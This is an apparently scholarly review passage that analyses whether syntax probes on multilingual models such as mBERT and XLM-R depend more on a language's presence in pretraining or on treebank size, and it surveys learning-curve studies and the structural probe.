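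But the languages absent from pretraining also tend to have smaller treebanks. Five of the six absent languages have the five smallest treebanks in the study, and the median treebank size is about 340 trees for absent languages and 4,997 for present ones. Those five languages could have low scores because mBERT never trained on their text, because the probe had too few trees, or both.

The smallest treebanks also give very noisy scores. The study does not report how they were divided into training and test sentences. If the test set was a tenth of the Skolt Sami treebank, it had about 250 words, and mBERT's 2.3-point shortfall against its baseline amounts to about six words. Scores of −2.6% and 3.0% may not reflect any real difference.

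### Pairs with treebanks of similar size

One way to separate presence in pretraining from treebank size is to compare an absent language with a present one whose treebank is about as large. K'iche', which is absent, has 1,435 trees, and Welsh, which is present, has 2,111. Pretraining in mBERT removes 10.6% of the baseline's errors for K'iche' and 29.0% for Welsh. The reductions are much lower in XLM-R, at −14.0% (an increase in errors) and 5.8%, but the gap between the two languages is about the same.

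The K'iche' and Welsh treebanks are less well matched than their tree counts suggest. *A corpus of K'iche' annotated for morphosyntactic structure* (Tyers and Henderson, 2021) describes a treebank in which about two thirds of the sentences are examples from a dictionary or from linguistic research. The K'iche' sentences average seven words, compared with almost 20 in the Welsh treebank. The probe learns one label per word, so it had about four times as many examples in Welsh. Short sentences probably also explain the unusually high random-weights score for K'iche', since a word in a seven-word sentence has few possible heads and most of them are close by.

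Ancient Greek and Bulgarian are a better pair to compare. Ancient Greek is absent from pretraining but has 25% more trees and 30% more words than Bulgarian, so any advantage from labelled data would favour it. Yet its error reduction in mBERT is 18.3%, against 53.8% for Bulgarian. The gap is also large with the other encodings (10.5% against 38.5% with offsets, and 11.5% against 43.8% with parser actions) and in XLM-R (19.3% against 42.5%).

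Ancient Greek also has nearly seven times as many trees as Welsh and almost five times as many words, but does worse in mBERT. With parser actions it barely beats Ligurian (11.5% against 10.9%), although it has 44 times as many trees. Evidently a large treebank did not make up for whatever mBERT lacked in Ancient Greek. This is the study's best evidence for the researchers' claim, but it comes from only one language.

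### The constituent treebanks

The other part of their argument uses the ten constituent treebanks. All are in languages present in pretraining, so they show the effect of treebank size by itself.

| Language | Trees | Error reduction, mBERT | Error reduction, XLM-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 5,000 | 37.3% | 17.5% |
| Hebrew | 5,000 | 56.4% | 29.5% |
| Polish | 6,578 | 59.8% | 45.0% |
| Basque | 7,577 | 35.7% | 20.2% |
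| Hungarian | 8,146 | 49.8% | 43.7% |
| French | 14,759 | 41.6% | 20.1% |
| Korean | 23,010 | 36.2% | 30.3% |
| English | 39,832 | 51.0% | 30.5% |
| German | 40,472 | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Chinese | 50,734 | 48.3% | 40.7% |

Error reduction shows no visible trend with treebank size. Polish, with 6,578 trees, has the highest error reduction in both models, and German, with more than six times as many, has the lowest in mBERT. A rank correlation is 1 if two lists put the languages in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite and around 0 if they are unrelated. Between treebank size and error reduction, it is −0.32 for mBERT and 0.24 for XLM-R, and with ten languages neither is distinguishable from zero.

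Given these results, tens of thousands of extra trees are unlikely to improve a linear probe much. The results don't show how a probe performs with few trees, because even the smallest of these treebanks is larger than nine of the 13 dependency treebanks. A probe may improve a lot between 200 and 5,000 trees and little after that.

### Treebank size within each group

The dependency treebanks cover the lower range, and size seems to matter there. Comparing languages separately within the absent and present groups removes the effect of presence. The table gives the rank correlations with error reduction.

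| Languages and measure | mBERT | XLM-R |
|---|---|---|
| Six absent, number of trees | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Seven present, number of trees | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| Seven present, number of labelled words | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Seven present, amount of pretraining text | −0.09 | 0.14 |

All the correlations with treebank size are positive. For the languages absent from mBERT, ranking by error reduction gives the same order as ranking by number of trees, except that Ligurian and Bhojpuri are swapped. Only 6 of the 720 possible orders would match that well or better. But with so few languages, a correlation must reach about 0.89 for six languages, or about 0.79 for seven, to pass the usual 5% test. Only the 0.94 and the 0.86 pass. The mBERT correlation for the present languages also depends on the encoding. It falls to 0.36 with offsets and rises to 0.75 with parser actions.

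To compare the two factors directly, one can fit a simple formula to all 13 languages:

error reduction = a + b × presence + c × log₁₀(trees)

Presence is 1 for a present language and 0 for an absent one. The number b is then the gain from being present, in percentage points, for a treebank of a given size, and c is the gain from having ten times as many trees. A least-squares fit gives these values:

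| Data | Gain from presence | Gain from ten times as many trees |
|---|---|---|
| mBERT, all 13 languages | 18 | 12 |
| mBERT without Ancient Greek | 12 | 17 |
| XLM-R, all 13 languages | 11 | 19 |
| XLM-R without Ancient Greek | 12 | 18 |

On the full mBERT data, a language's presence in pretraining has about the same effect as 26 times as many trees. That agrees with the researchers' claim for most realistic comparisons, though going from the smallest treebank to the largest would have a slightly larger effect, at 23 points. In XLM-R, presence has the same effect as only about four times as many trees. If Ancient Greek is left out, ten times as many trees have a larger effect than presence in mBERT too.

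The estimates are rough. For mBERT, the 95% interval runs from about 7 to 28 points for presence and from 4 to 20 for ten times as many trees. For XLM-R, the interval for presence includes zero. The formula also assumes that every tenfold increase in trees helps equally, which the constituent results make doubtful. So the data suggest that both factors matter, but can't establish which matters more.

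This fits poorly with Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' argument that it should be hard for a linear classifier to learn syntax from the trees alone. The baselines support that argument. The random-weights score for mBERT is unrelated to treebank size (rank correlation −0.03 over all 13 languages), and the largest treebank has the second-lowest baseline, at 6.6.

But the probe also uses the trees to learn which of the 768 numbers in a pretrained vector carry information about syntax, and how to turn them into labels. The random-weights baseline can't correct for this, because random vectors contain little information about syntax. A probe with only 100 labels to choose from would have to set 76,800 weights, and the whole Skolt Sami treebank has fewer than 2,500 words. A low score for Skolt Sami may mean that the vectors contain useful information but the probe had too few examples to learn to use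 it.

The training schedule could have made this worse. Each probe trained for 20 passes in batches of 128, which allowed at most 40 weight updates for Skolt Sami and almost 2,200 for Ancient Greek. The researchers report that the models had converged after 20 passes but give no details for individual treebanks. Giving every probe the same number of updates would have removed this doubt.

### Presence and amount of text

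The researchers write that languages absent from pretraining have clearly lower error reductions than present ones whether the treebank is big or small, but this is not true of XLM-R. Ancient Greek, which is absent, reaches 19.3%, ahead of Welsh (5.8%), Vietnamese (11.6%) and Chinese (16.0%). It also beats Welsh and Vietnamese with both other encodings, and Chinese with one of them. In the character-based CANINE-s, Ancient Greek (5.6%) again beats Welsh and Vietnamese, as well as Basque. For XLM-R, then, the claim depends on the other five absent languages, which all have small treebanks and did worse than their baselines.

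Scores don't rise consistently with the amount of pretraining text either. XLM-R was pretrained on 137.3 GB of Vietnamese and 2.0 GB of Basque, but its error reduction is more than twice as high for Basque. Across the seven languages present in pretraining, the rank correlation between gigabytes of text and error reduction is 0.14 for XLM-R and −0.09 for mBERT. In mBERT, Welsh, with less than 0.1 GB of Wikipedia text, does as well as Turkish, with 0.4 to 0.7 GB.

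The amount of text may still make a difference. Seven languages are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relation, and leaving out Vietnamese alone raises XLM-R's correlation from 0.14 to 0.49. After fine-tuning, XLM-R gets an LAS of 60.8 on Vietnamese, the lowest of the seven. As of 2020, the Vietnamese treebank contained errors from an automatic conversion, which may have lowered its scores.

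The constituent scores also provide very little evidence about the effect of more text, because the correlation for XLM-R changes sign when one entry is corrected. It is 0.31 with the amounts of text that the study lists, but −0.14 if the figure for Swedish is changed from 12.1 to 77.8 GB, which is probably the correct amount.

The study therefore supports the claim that a language's presence in the pretraining data matters for recovering its syntax, at least from mBERT. It cannot show whether a language needs 100 megabytes or 100 gigabytes of pretraining text before its syntax is easy to recover from the vectors.

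### Related languages in pretraining

Three of the six absent languages have a close relative in the pretraining data of both models: modern Greek for Ancient Greek, Italian for Ligurian and Hindi for Bhojpuri. Both models were therefore trained on some relevant text for these three, even though the languages themselves were absent.

The four smallest treebanks offer weak evidence that having a close relative in pretraining helps. With mBERT, Ligurian and Bhojpuri, which have close relatives in pretraining, scored above their baselines, while Skolt Sami and Guajajara, which do not, scored slightly below theirs. Ligurian and Bhojpuri also did better than Skolt Sami and Guajajara with XLM-R and with the other two encodings. However, their treebanks contain about three times as many words, so the amount of labelled data could again be the reason. K'iche' has no relative in pretraining and did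 better than all four, but it has four to seven times as many trees.

Modern Greek in the pretraining data probably raises the score for Ancient Greek. Greek web pages and encyclopedia articles may also quote ancient texts, which would put some Ancient Greek in the pretraining data itself. This could help explain why XLM-R, which was trained on much more web text, scores 67.7 on Ancient Greek after fine-tuning while mBERT scores only 51.7, by far XLM-R's largest lead on any of the treebanks. The study offers no way to test this explanation.

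If Greek text did help with Ancient Greek, comparing Ancient Greek with Bulgarian understates the effect of presence in pretraining, because Ancient Greek already had some of the benefit. But Bulgarian may have had similar help from related Slavic languages, so removing only the Bulgarian text might lower its score by less than the gap between the two languages implies.

### Genre, word order and the ceiling

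The treebanks also contain very different kinds of text. Universal Dependencies' *UD Ancient Greek Perseus* takes its sentences from Homer's *Iliad*, Hesiod, the tragedies of Aeschylus and Sophocles, and prose by Herodotus, Thucydides and others. Much of this is poetry, and Ancient Greek often separates words that belong together, which produces many of the crossing links described earlier. Some Greek characters in the treebank are also garbled, probably from a conversion.

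The Bulgarian treebank consists of news, legal texts and fiction. It comes from a larger collection of over 15,000 sentences, and the version Universal Dependencies distributes leaves out ellipses and some rare constructions. That makes it easier than a random sample of Bulgarian, so even models that knew both languages equally well would probably score higher on the Bulgarian sentences.

According to Universal Dependencies' *UD Welsh CCG*, most sentences in the Welsh treebank come from the Welsh Wikipedia, as does mBERT's Welsh pretraining text. mBERT may therefore have seen some of the test sentences in pretraining, though without their trees. Its error reduction exceeds XLM-R's by 23 points for Welsh, more than for any of the other six languages present in pretraining. The overlap might contribute to that gap, although the gap for Chinese is nearly as large, at 19 points.

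Error reduction treats every treebank as if a perfect score of 100 were within reach. In practice, some treebanks are so difficult or inconsistent that no parser comes close. One correction is to replace 100 with the score that the same model reaches after fine-tuning. The result is the share of the gap between the random and fine-tuned models that the frozen model covers:

share of the gap = (frozen − random) / (fine-tuned − random)

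For mBERT, the three largest cases in the matched comparisons come out as follows:

| Language | Random | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Error reduction | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ancient Greek | 6.6 | 23.7 | 51.7 | 18.3% | 37.9% |
| Welsh | 22.4 | 44.9 | 68.9 | 29.0% | 48.4% |
| Bulgarian | 20.8 | 63.4 | 90.4 | 53.8% | 61.2% |

The order stays the same, but the differences shrink. Bulgarian's error reduction is almost three times that of Ancient Greek, but its share of the gap is only 1.6 times as large. Among the other languages present in pretraining, Armenian has the lowest share at 41.9%, just four points above Ancient Greek. In XLM-R, the shares are 29.4% for Ancient Greek, 9.7% for Welsh and 47.3% for Bulgarian. The Bulgarian figure uses the fine-tuned score of 92.0 implied by the study's error column.

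However, this correction goes too far, because the fine-tuned score also depends on pretraining. If mBERT parses Ancient Greek badly after fine-tuning because its pretraining data included no Ancient Greek, dividing by that low score hides part of the effect of the missing data. Taking the ceiling from parsers that use neither mBERT nor XLM-R avoids this problem.

Such parsers do much better on Ancient Greek than fine-tuned mBERT, which has an LAS of 51.7. On the same treebank, Stanford NLP's *Model Performance* lists 74.0 for its Stanza parser, and *A State-of-the-Art Morphosyntactic Parser and Lemmatizer* (2024) reports 73.1 for another parser, odyCy. Stanza averages 79.0 over all treebanks, so Ancient Greek is harder than average.

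The most useful comparison comes from one parser trained on the same treebank release for both languages, using simpler word vectors (fastText) as input. CLARIN-PL, a Polish centre for language technology, reports that this parser scored 89.9 on Bulgarian, and the corresponding score for Ancient Greek is 70.3. With these scores as the ceilings, frozen mBERT covers 61.6% of the gap for Bulgarian and 26.8% for Ancient Greek.

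Treebank difficulty explains some of the difference between Ancient Greek and Bulgarian, but a large difference remains. Its likely causes include Ancient Greek's absence from the pretraining data, genre, word order and the way mBERT splits Ancient Greek words into pieces. The study can't separate their effects, because the two languages differ in all of them.

### A design that would separate the factors

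The solution is to vary both factors within the same language. Bulgarian would be a good choice because its treebank is large enough to cut down. An experimenter would train two versions of a model like mBERT from scratch, one with Bulgarian text and one with text from other languages in its place. Both versions would have the same vocabulary, settings and total amount of training. The experimenter would then train probes on 100, 1,000 and 8,000 Bulgarian trees, with each smaller set contained in the next, and score them all on the same test sentences.

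| Model | 100 trees | 1,000 trees | 8,000 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Bulgarian text | A | B | C |
| With Bulgarian text | D | E | F |

If the letters stand for LAS, D − A is the gain from including Bulgarian in pretraining when there are 100 trees, and F − C is the gain when there are 8,000. B − A is the gain from increasing the number of trees from 100 to 1,000 when the model had no Bulgarian in pretraining, and E − D is the corresponding gain when it did. Genre, word order and annotation are identical in all six cells, so they can't explain any differences. Running the same probes on randomized weights would provide the baseline.

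The grid also allows for one factor to change the effect of the other. Pretraining on Bulgarian text might encode syntax in a form the probe can pick up from 100 trees, in which case presence would help most when trees are scarce. Or the probe might need thousands of trees to use what the model learned, and presence would then help most with a large treebank. In either case, there would be no single answer to which factor matters more.

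The experimenter would need to repeat the grid for several languages and with several random starting points. Some versions should also leave out the language's close relatives, since a model trained without Bulgarian could still learn from Macedonian. To study amount as well as presence, the experimenter would add rows for models trained on, say, 10 MB, 100 MB and 1 GB of Bulgarian.

Filling in the columns takes little compute, because cutting down a treebank only requires training more small probes. Adding a row takes much more, because it requires pretraining another model. Most later experiments have therefore changed one factor at a time, either limiting the labelled trees or adding a language's text to pretraining.

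## Probes given smaller or equal amounts of training data

Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) varied the number of labelled trees as a side check in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, a study of 13 languages. Their mBERT probe found the right head for 71% of words in Russian, but only 52% in Turkish and 51% in Chinese (the unlabelled attachment score, or UAS, which ignores the name of the relation). Treebank size seemed the obvious reason, since the Russian treebank, with 48,814 sentences, was by far the largest of the 13, and the Turkish and Chinese ones, with 3,664 and 3,997, were the smallest.

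### Thirteen treebanks cut to 3,664 sentences

The probe was a structural probe, which learns two matrices. The first transforms the word vectors so that the squared distance between two words approximates the number of links between them in the tree. In "The dog chased a cat", "dog" and "cat" should be 2 apart, and "The" and "cat" 3 apart. The second matrix makes the squared length of a word's vector approximate its depth, which is 0 for "chased", 1 for "dog" and 2 for "The". A program then builds the tree with the smallest total distance, letting a word depend only on a shallower one. For mBERT, the two matrices have 768 × 768 weights each, about 1.2 million in total, so one would expect the probe to need many training trees.

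Kulmizev and colleagues cut every treebank to 3,664 sentences, the size of the Turkish one, and retrained the probes. Accuracy fell in some of mBERT's layers for the languages with the largest treebanks, such as Russian, Finnish and English, but the overall difference was minimal. Russian's larger treebank therefore probably doesn't explain most of its lead over Turkish and Chinese. Their main result, that the probe recovers Universal Dependencies trees better than trees in a rival annotation scheme, also hardly changed.

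However, the average understates the effect on the languages with large treebanks. Turkish lost no sentences, Chinese lost 8%, and eight of the 13 languages lost less than half. If scores had fallen only for the five languages with the largest treebanks, an average drop of one point across all 13 would mean an average drop of 2.6 points for those five.

As with K'iche' and Welsh, similar numbers of sentences can contain very different amounts of labelled data. In *A multilabel approach to morphosyntactic probing*, Shapiro, Paullada and Steinert-Threlkeld (2021) trained probes to recognise features such as case, number and tense in seven languages, using 800 sentences for each. Those sentences contained 24,345 words in Spanish but only 8,244 in Turkish. The Spanish and Afrikaans probes had the most words and did best, while the Turkish probe had the fewest and did worst. The languages had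 different sets of features to predict, so the results do not rank them fairly, but the researchers concluded that limiting the number of sentences may not be enough to make probes comparable.

The same problem affects the 13-language test. Shapiro and colleagues counted an average of about 36 words per sentence in the Arabic treebank and 10 in the Turkish one. Kulmizev and colleagues used both treebanks, so their cut left the Arabic probe with roughly three and a half times as many words as the Turkish one.

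The larger gap in the 2020 test is that it does not cover very small training sets. Cutting Russian to 3,664 sentences does not show how a probe would perform with 200 or 1,400. In the thirteen-treebank study, eight of the dependency treebanks had fewer than 3,664 trees, including those of five of the six languages absent from pretraining. mBERT was also pretrained on all 13 languages in the 2020 test, so the test shows only how a probe performs with fewer trees when the model has already trained on the language.

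### Seventeen languages with about 180 examples each

Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, kept the amount of labelled data almost constant, at a much lower level. The experiment used XGLM-1.7B, a left-to-right model whose pretraining covers all 17 languages tested. The probe classified subject-verb agreement as correct ("the dogs bark") or incorrect ("the dogs barks"). Its only input was the verb's vector from the model's middle layer.

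The sentences came from MultiBLiMP, a collection of minimal pairs (two sentences that differ only in one grammatical error). Rahbar used at most 300 pairs per language and trained each probe on 60% of them. Sixteen of the 17 probes therefore had 180 training pairs, and the Basque probe had 163.

The probes' accuracy averaged 0.729, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and reached 0.901 in Finnish. But they did no better than guessing in four languages: Hindi (0.375), Urdu (0.433), Turkish (0.493) and Arabic (0.497). The Basque probe had the least training data and still reached 0.755.

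Neither presence in pretraining nor the number of labelled pairs can explain these failures, because all 17 languages were in the pretraining data and had almost the same number of pairs. It may still be that 180 pairs are enough for Finnish and too few for Turkish. Basque is some evidence against that, but it is only one language.

Rahbar leaves three other explanations open. XGLM may have trained on too little text in the four languages, its vocabulary may split their words badly, or it may encode agreement differently in languages with their kinds of morphology. Probes at another layer or another position in the sentence might also have worked. The amount of pretraining text therefore remains a possible cause, although presence in the pretraining data has been ruled out.

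The individual scores are imprecise because each test set had only about 120 items. The standard error for a probe that is guessing is 4.6 percentage points, so the Turkish score is compatible with anything from 0.40 to 0.58. The Hindi score is 2.7 standard errors below chance, and a probe that is reliably wrong has picked up a real pattern and applied it backwards. Rahbar suspects that the labels were inverted or that the probe read the wrong word, so the Hindi result is poor evidence about syntax.

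### Distance and failed probes

Rahbar also tested each probe on the other 16 languages, which gives 272 ordered pairs. Accuracy fell with typological distance, a measure of how much two languages differ in grammatical features such as word order (correlation −0.66). This suggests that XGLM represents agreement in similar ways in similar languages.

But the probes' accuracy on their own languages also fell as a language's average distance from the other 16 increased (correlation −0.74). The five most distant languages are Turkish, Basque, Urdu, Hindi and Arabic, in that order, and only Basque has a working probe.

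Having too few training examples for some probes could alone produce the decline in transfer. Suppose XGLM represented agreement identically in all 17 languages, but the Turkish probe failed because it had too few examples. That probe would also score around 0.5 on the other 16 languages. Turkish is far from most of them, so most of these low scores would be at large distances, and distance would appear to reduce transfer.

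Leaving out the four languages whose probes failed weakens the correlation from −0.66 to −0.47 and reduces the share of the variation that distance explains from 43% to 22%. But those four include most of the very distant languages, and a correlation usually weakens when it covers a narrower range, so the drop doesn't show that failed probes caused half of the effect.

Rahbar looked for a fair comparison among all 2,380 ways of leaving out four languages. Only three other sets removed as much distance, and they gave correlations of −0.46, −0.33 and −0.48. The published distances imply that each of these sets consists of Basque and three of the four languages whose probes failed, so they cannot separate the two explanations either. The effect of distance therefore cannot be identified from this sample. Measuring it would require more distant languages with working probes, or close languages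 whose probes fail.

The 272 pairs also provide less evidence than 272 independent results would, because they come from only 17 languages, each of which appears in 32 pairs. A bad Turkish probe, for example, would distort 16 results, but an ordinary significance test would treat them as 16 separate findings. A permutation test accounts for this by shuffling the language names many times, keeping each language's results together, and counting how often the shuffled data produce a correlation at least as strong as the real one.

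The decline in transfer passed this test, as none of 10,000 shuffles matched it, but another result did not. Rahbar altered XGLM's internal vectors along the direction that one language's probe had learned, and measured how much this strengthened the model's preference for correct sentences in another language. The benefit seemed to shrink with distance, with a p-value of 0.0006 when every pair of languages counted as independent. With the 17 languages as the units, the p-value was 0.155, which is no evidence of a trend.

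### From ten sentences to a thousand

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2021), in *Examining Cross-lingual Contextual Embeddings with Orthogonal Structural Probes*, covered the low range that the 2020 test left out. They used a structural probe on mBERT and split its matrix into two parts, a rotation of the vectors and a list of 768 scaling factors. In one version, the probe learned the scaling factors jointly from all the languages but had to learn a separate rotation for each. The researchers then varied how many labelled sentences it had in the language under test, while it also trained on eight other languages. These are its UAS scores:

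| Labelled sentences | Chinese | Basque | Slovene | Finnish | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.4 | 39.1 | 35.4 | 37.3 | 36.6 |
| 10 | 37.0 | 39.6 | 35.8 | 40.2 | 38.1 |
| 50 | 45.1 | 50.0 | 55.1 | 49.3 | 49.9 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 52.9 | 54.8 |
| 1,000 | 60.6 | 66.0 | 72.8 | 63.8 | 65.8 |

(The study includes Arabic as well, but its printed scores with 10 or more sentences repeat those in another table that uses a different measure.)

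Ten labelled sentences added almost nothing. Each doubling of the data raised the average by about 5 points between 10 and 100 sentences, and by about 3.3 points between 100 and 1,000. The language model and its pretraining text stayed the same, so the additional labelled data accounts for the whole 28-point rise from 10 sentences to 1,000.

mBERT's vectors held more syntax than the low scores at the start suggest. With the same vectors and the same ten Chinese sentences, a second version of the probe scored 53.1 instead of 37.0, because it used one rotation for all languages and had already learned that rotation from the other languages. A probe trained on very few trees can therefore badly underestimate a model, which was one possible explanation for the low scores of Skolt Sami and Guajajara.

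Pretrained vectors can make a probe's predictions worse when it has few training examples. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) trained probes to name dependency relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, using from one example to a whole treebank. It measured how much the vectors improved on a baseline that used only how common each relation is. With little data, vectors from BERT and similar models made predictions worse than this baseline, because the probe fitted accidental patterns among the vectors' many numbers. Simpler word vectors (fastText) did not have this problem.

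The same experiments suggest that dependency relations need more labelled data than parts of speech. By the end of the treebank, the curves for parts of speech had nearly levelled off in every language except Marathi, but the curves for dependency relations had not.

### Word features and small samples

Probes need fewer examples to learn simpler properties. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) built 247 small tasks in 42 languages, such as deciding whether an English noun is singular or plural. Each task had 2,000 training sentences, each with one labelled word. With 100 sentences, probes on mBERT and XLM-R did much better than always choosing the most common answer. Average accuracy kept rising up to 2,000 sentences, the most that many of the smaller treebanks could supply.

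Memorising words cannot explain these results, because no labelled word appeared in both the training and test sets. The researchers also trained a small network from scratch on the same 2,000 sentences, and it beat at least one of the pretrained models on only eight of the 247 tasks. Overall, the pretrained models made about a third fewer errors than this network, so the 2,000 labels were not enough to replace pretraining.

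One of these tasks has nearly as many labelled words as the whole Skolt Sami treebank. But 60% of the tasks have only two possible answers, while a probe for trees must choose among dozens of combinations of links and relations. A probe therefore needs far fewer labelled words to learn to recognise plurals than to learn to parse.

The amount of labelled data also affects the baseline. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared trained models with models that had random weights on part-of-speech tagging and supertagging, which gives each word a detailed label for how it combines with its neighbours. The study used older English models and a classifier with a hidden layer of 1,000 units.

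With all the labelled data, a model with random weights scored within 3 points of the best trained model on parts of speech and within 8 points on supertags. With 1% of the data, it scored below a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag, while the best trained model lost only 2 points on parts of speech and 9 on supertags. Zhang and Bowman concluded that, given enough labels, the classifier could memorise combinations of neighbouring words even when the model was untrained.

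In this setting, pretraining matters most when labels are scarce. The thirteen-treebank study suggests the opposite, since its error reductions tended to rise with treebank size within each group of languages. This may be because its linear probe memorised little, so its baselines did not rise with more trees, and because its smallest treebanks were smaller than even 1% of the English data (several hundred long sentences). Pretraining's advantage may first grow with more labelled data, as the probe learns to extract syntax from the vectors, and later shrink if the classifier is powerful enough to learn the task without them.

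*On the data requirements of probing* (2022) describes how to estimate in advance the number of training examples needed to compare two probing set-ups. Researchers first compare the set-ups in a small pilot. They then put half the difference between the two scores into a formula for how far a probe's results may stray from its true performance, which gives the number of examples needed. If the difference is very small, the full comparison may not be worth making.

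Detecting a difference half as large generally takes about four times as much data. In the thirteen-treebank study, mBERT and its baseline differed by 42.6 points in Bulgarian but by only 2.3 in Skolt Sami. By that rule, detecting the Skolt Sami difference would take over 300 times as much data as detecting the Bulgarian one, but Skolt Sami had only about a sixtieth as much data as Bulgarian.

### Where more trees help a full parser

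Fine-tuning updates the whole model, so one might expect it to need more trees than a probe. *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum* (Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum, 2026) compares two multilingual encoders, fine-tuned as parsers, with an LSTM parser, an older and much smaller kind of network, which used fastText vectors. The encoders were RemBERT and AfroXLMR-large, a version of XLM-R with extra pretraining on 17 African languages. The table gives the LAS for seven of the paper's 12 languages.

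| Language | Training sentences | LSTM parser | AfroXLMR-large | RemBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xhosa | 369 | 70.4 | 66.0 | 61.1 |
| Hausa | 690 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| Wolof | 736 | 79.6 | 78.1 | 77.0 |
| Swahili | 1,187 | 79.5 | 78.5 | 75.8 |
| Turkish | 4,508 | 67.4 | 72.8 | 73.1 |
| Romanian | 7,619 | 87.2 | 90.6 | 90.5 |
| French | 10,000 | 93.5 | 95.8 | 95.5 |

RemBERT made 31% more errors than the LSTM parser on Xhosa and 31% fewer on French. Guan and colleagues fitted a line to the results for all 12 languages and estimated that AfroXLMR-large overtakes the LSTM at about 850 sentences and that RemBERT does so at about 1,340. These estimates are rough, since AfroXLMR-large did better than the LSTM on Hausa with 690 sentences and worse on Swahili with 1,187.

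The comparison has two weaknesses. The LSTM parser received the treebanks' hand-annotated parts of speech as input, but the other two parsers are not described as receiving them. This would favour the LSTM most where there are few trees to learn from. The researchers also compared different languages instead of cutting down one language's treebank, so the crossing point may partly reflect how much text the encoders were pretrained on in each language, which is far more for French than for Xhosa. They recommend cutting down larger treebanks as the next step.

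The LSTM parser's Turkish result helps explain the 2020 probing scores. The parser did worse on Turkish than on any other language, although only three languages had more training sentences. It was trained on the same treebank on which mBERT's probe scored a UAS of 52. Since a parser that doesn't use mBERT also struggled with this treebank, the treebank itself is probably difficult, regardless of its size or what mBERT knows of Turkish.

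A fine-tuned parser also keeps improving with more data after a probe's gains have slowed. Limisiewicz and Mareček quote scores for a fine-tuned mBERT parser that rose from 57.7 with ten Chinese sentences to 80.1 with 1,000, while the probe with its own rotation reached only 60.6. But for the simpler word features, Acs and colleagues found that fine-tuning mBERT on 2,000 examples gave slightly lower accuracy than leaving it frozen.

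### The learning curve so far

No experiment has trained one tree probe in one language on amounts of data ranging from a few sentences to tens of thousands and reported its attachment scores. The curve below combines results from different probes and languages, so its overall shape is more reliable than the exact scores. For example, a Chinese probe trained on 3,997 sentences scored 51 UAS in the 2020 study, while one trained on 1,000 sentences scored 60.6 in the 2021 study.

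| Labelled sentences | Effect of more data | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | almost none | Limisiewicz and Mareček, four languages |
| 10 to 100 | about 5 points of UAS per doubling | Limisiewicz and Mareček, four languages |
| 100 to 1,000 | about 3.3 points per doubling | Limisiewicz and Mareček, four languages |
| 1,000 to 3,664 | not measured for UAS; word features still improve up to 2,000 | Acs and colleagues, 42 languages |
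| 3,664 to 48,814 | very small on average | Kulmizev and colleagues, 13 languages |

The curve must flatten somewhere above 1,000 sentences. The 2020 cut in training data was slightly more than one halving per treebank on average. At 3.3 points per halving, the average score would have dropped by about 3.6 points, and the Russian score by about 12. The researchers are unlikely to have called such drops minimal, since they treated a gap of 3 to 4 points between annotation schemes as a main finding. But the flattening may apply only to finding heads, because the curves for naming relations were still rising at the end of the treebank. LAS, the measure in the thirteen-treebank study, depends on both heads and relations.

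The five smallest treebanks in that study lie on or near the steep part of this curve, so their low scores could be due in large part to a lack of trees. Ancient Greek and Bulgarian, with more than 11,000 trees each, lie on the flat part, where a difference in treebank size should barely affect scores. This strengthens the case that something else, possibly presence in pretraining, explains the gap between them.

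Probe scores have been plotted against the number of training trees only for languages in the model's pretraining data. A probe for an absent language might level off at the same number of trees with a lower score, or it might keep improving with many more trees because the syntax is harder to find in the vectors. Ancient Greek is the natural choice for testing this, because it is the only absent language in the thirteen-treebank study with enough trees to train the same probe on 100, 1,000 and 10,000.

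## Probes tested on languages they were not trained on

A probe with no labelled sentences in the test language can still learn from trees in other languages, and those trees should help if mBERT represents syntax in similar ways across languages. Chi and colleagues tested this in 2020 on 11 languages. Probes trained only on other languages recovered an average of 70.4% of the links in the test language's trees, compared with 76.8% for probes trained on the test language.

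### The structural probe

Their tool, the structural probe, comes from John Hewitt and Christopher Manning. Hewitt explains the reasoning behind it in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019). The probe's targets are the distances between words in the tree, counted in links. For "The dog chased a cat", they are:

| | The | dog | chased | a | cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
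| dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| chased | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| cat | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four pairs at distance 1 are the four links of the tree, so the distances are enough to rebuild the tree, except for the direction and name of each link.

The distances between mBERT's own vectors don't match these targets, because the vectors also reflect meaning, position and much else. The probe therefore learns a matrix B with 768 columns and k rows, which maps each word's vector h to a point in a space of k dimensions. The predicted distance between words i and j is the squared distance between their points:

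d_B(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

Squaring matters because squared distances can match any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. If "chased" is at (0, 0, 0, 0) and each link adds 1 in its own direction, then "dog" is at (1, 0, 0, 0), "The" at (1, 1, 0, 0), "cat" at (0, 0, 1, 0) and "a" at (0, 0, 1, 1). "The" and "a" differ by 1 in all four directions, so their squared distance is 4, which matches the four links between them in the tree. Ordinary distances fail once a verb has three dependents. Each pair of dependents would have to be 2 apart, with the verb 1 from both, so the verb would have to lie exactly halfway between all three pairs, which is impossible. Hewitt also reports that squared distances worked considerably better in practice.

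Training looks for the B that makes the predicted distances as close as possible to the tree distances d_T. It minimises

Σ_s (1 / n_s²) Σ_i,j | d_T(i, j) − d_B(i, j) |

where the first sum runs over the training sentences, n_s is the number of words in sentence s, and the second sum runs over all pairs of its words. A 50-word sentence has 100 times as many pairs as a five-word one, and dividing by n_s² stops it from counting 100 times as much.

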